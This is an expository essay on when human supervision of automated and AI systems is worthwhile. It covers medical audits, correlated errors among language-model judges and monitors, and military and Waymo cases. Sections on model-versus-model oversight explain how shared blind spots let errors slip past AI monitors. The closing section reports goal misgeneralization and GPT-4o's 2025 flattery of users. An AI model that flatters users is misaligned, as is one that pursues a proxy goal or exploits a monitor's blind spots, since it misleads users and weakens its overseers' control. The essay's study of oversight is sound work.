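Audits have exposed serious failures in medical software that was already in use. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn doctors of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that researchers later examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors made the final decision about every patient, but they saw the alerts one at a time and could not tell how often the model failed overall.

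Another audit, by Obermeyer and colleagues, examined software that selected patients for extra care. The software used past spending as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Health providers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software selected too few Black patients. This was a blind spot because the software predicted spending well and its users had no reason to suspect a problem.

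Both failures were common enough to stand out in the records, but audits are much worse at finding rare errors. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans that the software had tagged as normal. If a hospital had let the software clear those scans and then checked a random 1,000 of them, the sample would have had only about a 16% chance of including any of the 45 cancers. The hospital would have learned more by reviewing the earlier scans of women who later developed cancer.

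### Two tests outside medicine

A machine can also narrow the options and leave the choice to a person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people, who played a game in which they put out a spreading forest fire one square at a time. An AI program scored every burning square, and players could choose only among those that scored close to the best. The researchers varied how close a score had to be. At one extreme players had no choice, and at the other they could pick any burning square.

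With the best setting, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the program alone. They didn't have to judge when to trust the program, because it had already removed the options it rated worst. But where the program has a blind spot, it may remove the right option, and then the person cannot choose it even if they recognize it. The game was also simple, and a small gain there may not carry over to real emergencies.

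Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared what they call human control and human oversight. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants ordered stock for a simulated shop, which earned money on sales and paid to store unsold goods. The scores below are based on profit:

| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| Person decides, with a standard formula's advice | 0.466 |
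| Person decides, with a language model's advice (control) | 0.534 |
| Model decides, with a person's guidance every four rounds (oversight) | 0.464 |
| Model alone | 0.482 |

The model received the formula's advice in each case. People who made every decision improved on the model's results, partly because they noticed missing orders that the model failed to detect. People who gave occasional guidance made no measurable improvement, and their shops may have done slightly worse than the model alone. Occasional guidance was less work than making every decision, but so is leaving the model to run the shop. The experiment covered three products and one class, so it can't settle how often a person should step in.

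### Accuracy, labour and the choice of comparison

A hospital deciding whether to introduce AI wants to know if it would improve on current practice. A hospital that already has good software wants to know whether involving a person gives better results than using the software alone.

| Arrangement | Compared with people alone | Compared with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: language models in diagnosis | No clear gain in 2024, better in 2026 | Worse in 2024, and worse than many systems in 2026 |
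| Partial deferral: MASAI | More cancers found, 44% less reading | Not tested |
| Safety net: PRAIM | More cancers found | Not tested |
| Safety net: Kenya | Better notes, no clear effect on health | Not tested |
| Independent opinions: ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and software | Slightly more cancers found, one reader fewer | Slightly more cancers found |
| Independent opinions: Zöller and colleagues | More accurate | More accurate |

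Accuracy fell most clearly below the machine's own when language models advised doctors, even though the doctors made the final decision and could have copied the model's answer. In PRAIM's calculation, full deferral mainly saved labour, since almost all of the improvement in detection remained if radiologists did not read the scans tagged as normal. Combining independent opinions has the best record of improving on the machine, but it requires a full human judgement for each case.

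## Whether other AI systems could do the supervising

If independent opinions have the best record, an obvious way to save the doctor's time is to get the second opinion from another machine. A second AI system can check every case at little cost, and on many tasks it is more accurate than the person it would replace. Using AI systems to check one another is already common. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes language models that grade other models' answers, filter their training data and monitor their behaviour in use. On this view, the argument for supervision shows that a machine needs an independent check, but not that a human must do the checking.

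People's errors are not fully independent of one another either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which teams of programmers worked separately and still made correlated mistakes. It responds that the important overlap is between the checker's errors and those of the system being checked. A person and a model learn so differently that their errors should overlap less than those of two models. For example, altered images that reliably fool one image classifier mislead people much less often, and only under severe time limits.

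### What a second machine would have to add

Suppose two judges decide whether claims are true, and the danger is a false claim that both accept. Gorbett and colleagues write the share of false claims that get past both as

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ · √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) · √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares that each judge accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent. If the weaker judge repeats every error of the better one, both accept 5%. The overlap alone changes the result tenfold.

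The formula also shows how much less accurate a more independent checker can be and still be as good a check. Suppose the supervised system and a second model each accept 5% of false claims. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.60 between two models, and 0.41 between people and a model. At a correlation of 0.60, 3.1% of false claims get past both the system and the second model. At 0.41, a person could accept almost 10% of false claims and still be as good a check as the second model. A person who accepted 20% would be a worse check, because 4.6% of false claims would get past both the system and the person. The error rates are invented, and the calculation ignores true claims that the checker wrongly rejects. But it suggests that a person can be somewhat less accurate than a second model, though not much less, and still be more useful.

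### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of models. For each pair, they counted only the questions that both models got wrong, which excludes agreement that comes from both being right.

| Ranking | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
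|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak comparison, since a tempting wrong answer would attract many people too. But pairs of models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A customer who buys a second model from another company to check the first may therefore get many of the same mistakes.

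Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges to mark the others' answers. When a judge and the model it was marking had made the same mistake, the judge marked the answer as correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves. They underrated stronger models, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A weaker model supervising a stronger one would raise false alarms for the same reason.

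Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether models become more similar as they improve. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are usually right. Their measure removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

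Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On their similarity scale, 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. All the similarity scores came from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers could not show that the resemblance caused the higher marks.

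Newer models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth

9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but this comparison favours people, because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models did no better on a separate task with fixed answers, where the nine were worth 2.0 votes.

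Even in a very large panel, every model can fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among these models, and no rule for choosing one of their answers, could have scored above 94.8%. Such shared failures are a reason to involve a human supervisor only if the person does better on those problems, and few supervisors could solve a problem that all 67 models failed.

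People may well be better supervisors than other models when the task is to spot fakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to identify synthetic images presented as legal evidence. The correlation between any two models' results was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. The evidence on forecasting is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. But *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found that people's forecasting errors were quite strongly correlated with a model's on one of its question sets.

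### Teams of deliberately different machines

Developers can also train machines to differ from one another. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) did this with a chess-playing AlphaZero in *Diversifying AI*. They started with positions that people had collected or composed to confuse chess programs. Human players can solve most of these positions, but a version of AlphaZero solved less than 4% of one set of 53, even with a million search steps per position.

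The ten players on their team shared one neural network, with an extra input to indicate which player was choosing the move. All ten earned a reward for winning, and nine earned another for keeping their pieces on different squares from those of their most similar teammate. The players came to prefer different openings and pawn structures. To solve a puzzle, each player searched separately, and a rule then picked one player's move using the searches' estimates of how good the moves were.

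On a set of 200 hard puzzles, the team solved 9 percentage points more than its tenth player did alone. On four other sets, including the 53 positions, the difference was between −0.6 and +1.7 points. An oracle that picked a player with the right answer whenever there was one would have done much better, so the team often failed to choose a solution that one of its players had found. Teams of people and machines also have trouble choosing the right answer. Choosing was easier in ordinary games, because the researchers could pick the player with the best past results in each opening. This raised the team's score against AlphaZero from 54% to 57%, a lead of about 50 rating points.

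Practice on the difficult positions helped far more than diversity did. When AlphaZero could start its self-play games from the 53 positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96% of them. But training on one of the best-known positions, composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, did little to improve its results on another. The machines could correct a weakness once somebody had pointed it out, and in this case chess players had done so.

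Diversity has also helped language models. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 0.35 on nine optimisation tasks, such as packing circles into a small space, compared with 0.22 for three copies of GPT-4o and 0.25 for three copies of Gemini. Unlike the mixed team, each same-model team scored zero on at least one task. Such tasks suit a mixed team because a program can measure which answer is best without anyone having to judge.

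A different model can also be a good checker without being stronger than the one it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, the stronger model was better. Having one model play several roles is a poor substitute for using different models because, as *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues, a model told to play devil's advocate still has the same training.

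Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit in choosing models from different families. They tested 15 openly available models and read the models' internal activity to determine which claims each one accepted. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An organisation that picks a less accurate checker just because it comes from another company could be worse off.

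### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

An AI may judge most cases better than people do and still be able to identify the few that people judge better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater checked each sentence for accuracy 50 times, searching the web each time. Its confidence was the share of checks that gave the most common verdict.

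The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations from web pages were the only help that clearly improved accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without help, and when the AI was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided people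 when it was wrong. When people saw only the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

Some of that last gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7% on the full set. The evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the result on, which tends to make the improvement look larger than it would be on new sentences.

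Similar rules failed for Shi and colleagues. This method worked, probably because the AI rater's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. But the system still accepted about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors without asking a person, because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above the threshold (both counts are calculated from the published percentages).

### Amplified oversight

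Jain and colleagues present their work as a form of amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI, even AI that outperforms them. Many researchers call this scalable oversight. One version trains a model to criticise another model's work, so a person can check a specific complaint instead of searching for errors. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In constitutional AI, people write principles and a model uses them to judge other models' answers.

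Results so far are mixed. Jain and colleagues cite a study of CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also cite experiments in which debate helped only if the debaters had information the judge lacked. In their own test, showing people arguments for both verdicts stopped them from relying too heavily on the AI but did not make them more accurate.

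All these methods still depend on human judgement. A person decides the debate or writes the principles, and in the fact-checking study careful human raters supplied the answers that counted as correct. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that there is a limit to how far AI judges can replace such answers. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistical correction can at most halve the number of known correct answers needed. An organisation that uses its best model to supervise a model of equal ability would still need many answers from another source.

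People also decide what the machine is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer without a statement of what a program is for can only compare code with code. An AI reviewer from another company will make different mistakes, but without that statement it still cannot notice when a program works well but does the wrong job. Jain and colleagues add that people are by definition the authority on their own preferences. This is a good reason to consult people about aims, but a much weaker reason to have them check each factual judgement.

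### What would make human judgement dispensable

Where a machine can check each answer exactly, as with computer-checked proofs, nobody needs to judge the answers one by one. Elsewhere, before leaving supervision to machines, an organisation would have to show that people cannot usefully correct the errors its machines share. It could test this by taking cases on which several machines agree, finding the right answers another way, such as waiting for the outcome, and checking whether adding a person's opinion improves the results. The test would need to include enough unusual cases to reveal a shared blind spot.

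Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They give two models a true statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false statement, which a systematic blind spot could easily cause. The researchers also trained a program to recognise shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one claim that the models had rightly accepted, the program ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of question and 64% to 66% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

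Experiments show that people need not judge every case. In the fact-checking study, the AI was more accurate than people on sentences where its confidence was high, so sending all those sentences to people would have made the results worse. But no experiment described here shows that an organisation could do without human judgement altogether. The closest comparison is Zöller and colleagues' study of diagnoses, in which groups that combined doctors and models outperformed groups of models alone, though its models are now old.

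*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that each hospital measure how much a model's errors overlap with its own clinicians' errors before introducing the model. The same audit could compare a clinician with a second model, as long as it included cases on which the two models agree.

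## When the cost of rare errors justifies a human check

A supervisor who causes more errors than they correct can still be worth having if the errors they correct are much worse. In the earlier example of a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases, the supervisor corrected 8 errors in 10,000 cases and wrongly overrode 500 correct decisions. That would be worthwhile if each of the 8 errors would have killed somebody and each wrong override only delayed a payment by an hour. Premise 5 therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does as well as how often it happens.

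### The break-even condition

As before, *e* is the machine's error rate, *h* the share of errors caught and *f* the share of correct decisions overruled. Let *L* be the harm avoided by catching an error, *M* the harm done by a false override, and *c* the cost in time and labour of checking one decision. A check pays for itself if

*e* · *h* · *L* > (1 − *e*) · *f* · *M* + *c*.

Suppose the machine makes one error in 1,000 decisions, and the supervisor catches half of the errors but wrongly overrides 1% of the correct decisions. In 100,000 decisions, the supervisor catches 50 errors and makes 999 false overrides. Even before counting the cost of checking, the supervisor does more good than harm only if an uncaught error is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false override.

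Labour can raise that figure a lot, because the supervisor checks 2,000 decisions for every error caught. If a false override costs £50 and a check costs £1, the check pays only if an uncaught error costs about £3,000, or 60 times as much as a false override. The table keeps the same supervisor and changes only the machine:

| Machine's error rate | Decisions checked per error caught | False overrides per error caught |
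|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 |

The last column also gives the ratio of harms at which a human check breaks even, before counting the labour of checking. This ratio is probably too low for the most reliable machines, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

In practice, people may not know which row of the table applies. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) recalls that after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. With the supervisor in the table, a check would be justified at the engineers' estimate if an error were more than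 twice as harmful as a false override, but at the managers' estimate only if it were more than 2,000 times as harmful. A second shuttle was lost less than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer.

### Which decisions are worth checking

The relevant error rate is the rate among the decisions the person checks. Suppose a bank's software makes 100 errors in 100,000 payments, and 40 of those errors are among the 400 largest payments. A supervisor who catches half of the errors in the payments she checks would have to check 2,000 payments per error caught if she checked them all, but only 20 if she checked just the 400 largest. Errors in the largest payments are also likely to cost more.

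A person who is only allowed to stop the machine has a narrower job, because they need to check only the actions it is about to take. The worst they can do is block a good action. This does little harm when doing nothing is safe, as when a bank holds a payment overnight. But if inaction is dangerous, as when a missile is approaching, it can be as harmful as the error the person meant to prevent.

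A human supervisor who can start an action as well as stop one can cause harm that the machine would not have caused. In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, like an attacking fighter. Ding partly blames the design of the display, which did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change during combat. An engineer who had served on warships with earlier versions of the system had argued for such an indicator during development.

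If a supervisor can start an action as harmful as the machine's worst error, *L* and *M* may be about equal. The condition is then that the supervisor must prevent more errors than they cause. If the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions and the supervisor catches half of its errors, the supervisor would have to wrongly override fewer than one in about 2,000 correct decisions.

Whether the harm can be undone also matters, because *L* is the harm that the check avoids, which may be less than the harm the error does. If a bank wrongly charges a customer and refunds the money a week later, checking the charge in advance would have saved only a week's inconvenience. If an error kills someone, a later review can help only other people. Waiting is also more valuable when an action is irreversible. A crew that holds its fire can still shoot a few seconds later if the threat leaves enough time, but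 it may be unable to take back a shot.

### One fault in many machines

Suppose 1,000 clinics each make one decision a day, with a one-in-1,000 chance of error. If a different doctor decides in each clinic and their errors are independent, there will be about one error a day, and more than five on fewer than one day in 1,000. If all the clinics use the same software and a fault affects every copy, there may be no errors for 999 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same, but a health service that can cope with one wrongly discharged patient a day may be unable to cope with 1,000 in a single day.

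Scharre measures this danger by a system's damage potential, meaning the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the system works and how long correction takes. *L* in the break-even condition should therefore include every later case that the same fault would have affected. A person who notices the first error and can stop every copy may prevent hundreds of others, which could justify a check that would never be worthwhile in a single clinic.

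Shared software is easier to correct than people are, because one repair fixes every copy, whereas an employer has to retrain people one at a time. People's mistakes are also only partly independent. An army that trains every crew to trust the same computer, for example, teaches them all the same error.

### Petrov and the false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's nuclear early-warning system. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. That night the computers signalled the launch of an American missile, then four more.

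Petrov's job was to pass such warnings up the chain of command. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system gave the alert its highest level of reliability. The signal had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was suspicious of an alert that strong and clear. Radar operators told him they had seen no missiles. His instructions were to rely on the computer, but he reported a malfunction to army headquarters. He knew he was right only when 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. The cause was a blinding light that happened to hit the centre of the satellite's sensor, according to TIME's obituary of Petrov.

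Petrov was never sure whether the attack was real, and he later put the odds at 50-50. At even odds, it is right to withhold the alarm if a nuclear war started by mistake would be worse than a late response to a real attack. Reporting real missiles would not have stopped them, and the first explosions would have revealed the attack within minutes. A Soviet general might have replied that the country could lose its ability to retaliate in those minutes, and that it relied on the threat of retaliation to deter an attack.

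The odds that an alarm is real also depend on how often such attacks happen. The United States has never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so every alarm of one has been false, even if alarms were rare. An officer who considered only how often the computers raised a false alarm on an ordinary night would have trusted the alarm far too much.

Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch an error of this kind, but one case gives little indication of how often people would. He believed that his colleagues, who had only military training, would have passed on the warning. No one knows what would have happened if the warning had been passed on. The BBC considers a retaliatory strike almost certain in the political climate of the time, while Scharre says we can only guess at the outcome. Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe the warning.

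### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. People were in charge of the batteries both times.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found several things wrong at once:

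- The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The ministry also found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Petrov had heard from radar operators who were watching independently, but the Patriot crew had little information besides the system's display.

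Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, to allow a second look before the system fired (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Later, radar interference caused a battery to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But because the battery was in automatic mode, a ready launcher fired without further permission. The Patriot missile searched for the reported target and found the F-18.

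Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A general described the crews' task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of tests had already shown that the computer misclassified aircraft and missiles, but nobody had included this in the crews' training.

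Patriot's error rate can be measured per allied flight or per engagement, and a crew deciding whether to let the system fire needs the rate per engagement. Allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign (Defense Science Board, 2005), and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. But US batteries engaged only 11 targets, nine of them real ballistic missiles, so 18% of the decisions to fire were wrong.

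None of the nine missiles in the 11 engagements caused any damage or deaths. Suppose better-trained crews had stopped half of the mistaken shots but wrongly held fire against one real missile in ten. They would have saved about one aircraft and let through about one missile (0.9 on average). The check would then have been worthwhile only if losing an aircraft was at least roughly as bad as letting a missile through. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise answer, but the calculation shows why crews should not just become more reluctant to fire.

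The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more control over the system's major actions. The Air Force went further after the second shootdown and stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that, but Hawley writes that the rule took the batteries out of the fight, since there is often no time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives.

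### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars have a very good average record. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways, saying they pose an 'imminent hazard'* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports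 that the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions at the closure.

The ban could cause injuries. Suppose the 82% figure held on freeways and everyone who could no longer take a Waymo rode in a human-driven car instead. If human drivers would have 100 injury crashes on those journeys, Waymo's cars would have 18, so the ban would add 82. The ban would reduce harm overall only if the fault would eventually have caused more harm than those 82 crashes, for instance by sending cars into road crews at high speed.

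That calculation is probably too favourable to Waymo. The 82% is an average over all its driverless miles, so the reduction on freeways alone may be smaller. A ban also does less harm if it is short. Stopping freeway rides for a few weeks while the company looks for the cause might add few crashes, whereas a road worker's death is irreversible.

Three cars in one closure also suggest a shared fault more than three separate mistakes, although badly placed cones can mislead human drivers too. Waymo seems to have treated the problem as one that could recur elsewhere. California's order applied only within the state, but *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. This was the second such halt in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California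 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

### Scharre's argument for combined control

Scharre argues that the best weapons systems combine people and machines, so there is no need to choose between them. A person can have three jobs: operating the weapon, judging whether the attack is justified, and stepping in if something goes wrong. Machines may take over the first job and do it more accurately. Scharre wants people to keep the other two because machines are "brittle", meaning they can fail badly in situations their makers did not foresee.

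One of his examples is from the Kosovo war in April 1999, when an American crew was steering a missile by its camera towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The crew had less time than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, but they were already controlling the missile and could see the target for themselves.

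Scharre's model for the future is C-RAM, which protects US bases from rockets and mortar rounds. The computer tracks incoming rounds and marks zones around friendly aircraft where it will not fire. A person then confirms that the target is real and the area is clear, and presses a button to authorise the shot. Because each shot needs separate permission, one mistake does not automatically lead to another.

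He uses the Patriot shootdowns as evidence for this view. People failed to prevent either one but regained control afterwards, whereas a fully automatic battery could have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is plausible, but people did not regain control easily. Their first correction, putting the launchers on standby, failed to save the F-18.

The main objection is that a person can be useless when decisions must be made quickly. Scharre's argument relies partly on chess teams that combine people and computers, and he concedes in a footnote, citing Tyler Cowen, that people add nothing in very fast games and will need more and more time to contribute as computers improve. People have since come to add much less even in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move.

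By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries already have defences that can fire without waiting for human approval, because a large attack could overwhelm human operators. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some military planners worry that waiting for people already slows high-stakes decisions dangerously. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, reject Scharre's view of the future. They expect artificial intelligence to direct teams of human fighters more often than people direct teams of robots. If they are right, the person will carry out the machine's decisions instead of checking them.

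ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy proposal, would guarantee operators a minimum time to decide, because a person with less than a few seconds can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice. But it exempts defences that have to react immediately, where the objection about speed is strongest. Having a few seconds also helps only if the operator has something to look at, as the Kosovo crew did.

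### Supervision when there is no time to decide

When a machine acts too fast for people to judge each decision, they can still set limits in advance. C-RAM has no-fire zones, for example, and the Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for aircraft returning to base. People can also limit how many times a weapon fires, even if they don't know what might go wrong. If a battery may fire only two missiles before a person has to approve more, an unforeseen fault can waste or misdirect at most two. This limit could be fatal in a large attack, so it makes sense only where such attacks are unlikely or other batteries can help.

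Stock exchanges combine automatic limits with human judgement. On 6 May 2010, trading programs helped to drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10% in minutes, too fast for people to intervene. Regulators then introduced "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when prices fall too quickly and give people time to investigate. Defense One (2015) published a proposal for similar "human circuit breakers" in weapons. Halts also have drawbacks, and on one day in August 2015 exchanges triggered more than 1,000 of them. Scharre adds that war has no equivalent of the stock market regulator, who can stop all sides at once.

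Remote help suits machines that can wait safely. A driverless car that can't interpret a construction closure could stop and request instructions from a remote operator. This has the same weakness as deferral in medicine, because a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one with high confidence will not request help. Remote help also depends on a connection, so designers have to decide in advance what the machine does if it loses contact. Scharre distinguishes weapons that then attack only targets people have already approved from weapons that continue to choose new ones. Stopping is the obvious default for a car, but a car stopped in a fast lane is also a hazard.

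People can also withdraw every copy of a machine once a fault appears, as Waymo did on freeways. Recall doesn't require quick reactions, and it deals with a shared fault more thoroughly than a supervisor who corrects one car at a time. But someone has to connect the incidents and have the authority to act, and the first few errors will already have happened. Those errors injured nobody in Waymo's case, but for a nuclear alarm, recall would not replace an officer who doubts the first warning.

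## Supervision when the machine may have the wrong goal

KataGo misjudged the position when it lost its rings of stones, but its goal of winning was right. If a machine has the wrong goal, more skill may make the results worse, and a supervisor who better understands the purpose of the task can help.

### Skill at the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper, showed that a program can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. The program learned to play a simple video game in which it earned a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still avoided obstacles well but headed for the end of the level. No score could have revealed the problem while the coin stayed at the end, because reaching the coin and reaching the end took the same moves.

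Often the score itself is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. They tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. The four compete for users' limited attention, so in the model their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5 and none can fall below zero:

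| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | System's score | Value to designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| After optimisation | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises by 41% while the value to the designers falls by 29%. Testing on more users would not expose the problem, because the score doesn't measure variety or well-being.

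Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete goal can eventually leave people worse off, with no limit to the loss. This happens only if the things the goal omits can get bad enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for the loss indefinitely. In their model, people can avoid the loss by revising the goal at regular intervals, which is a form of supervision.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers noticed something that the scores left out. They felt that the model's behaviour was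 slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI trusted the good results and launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days after completing the launch.

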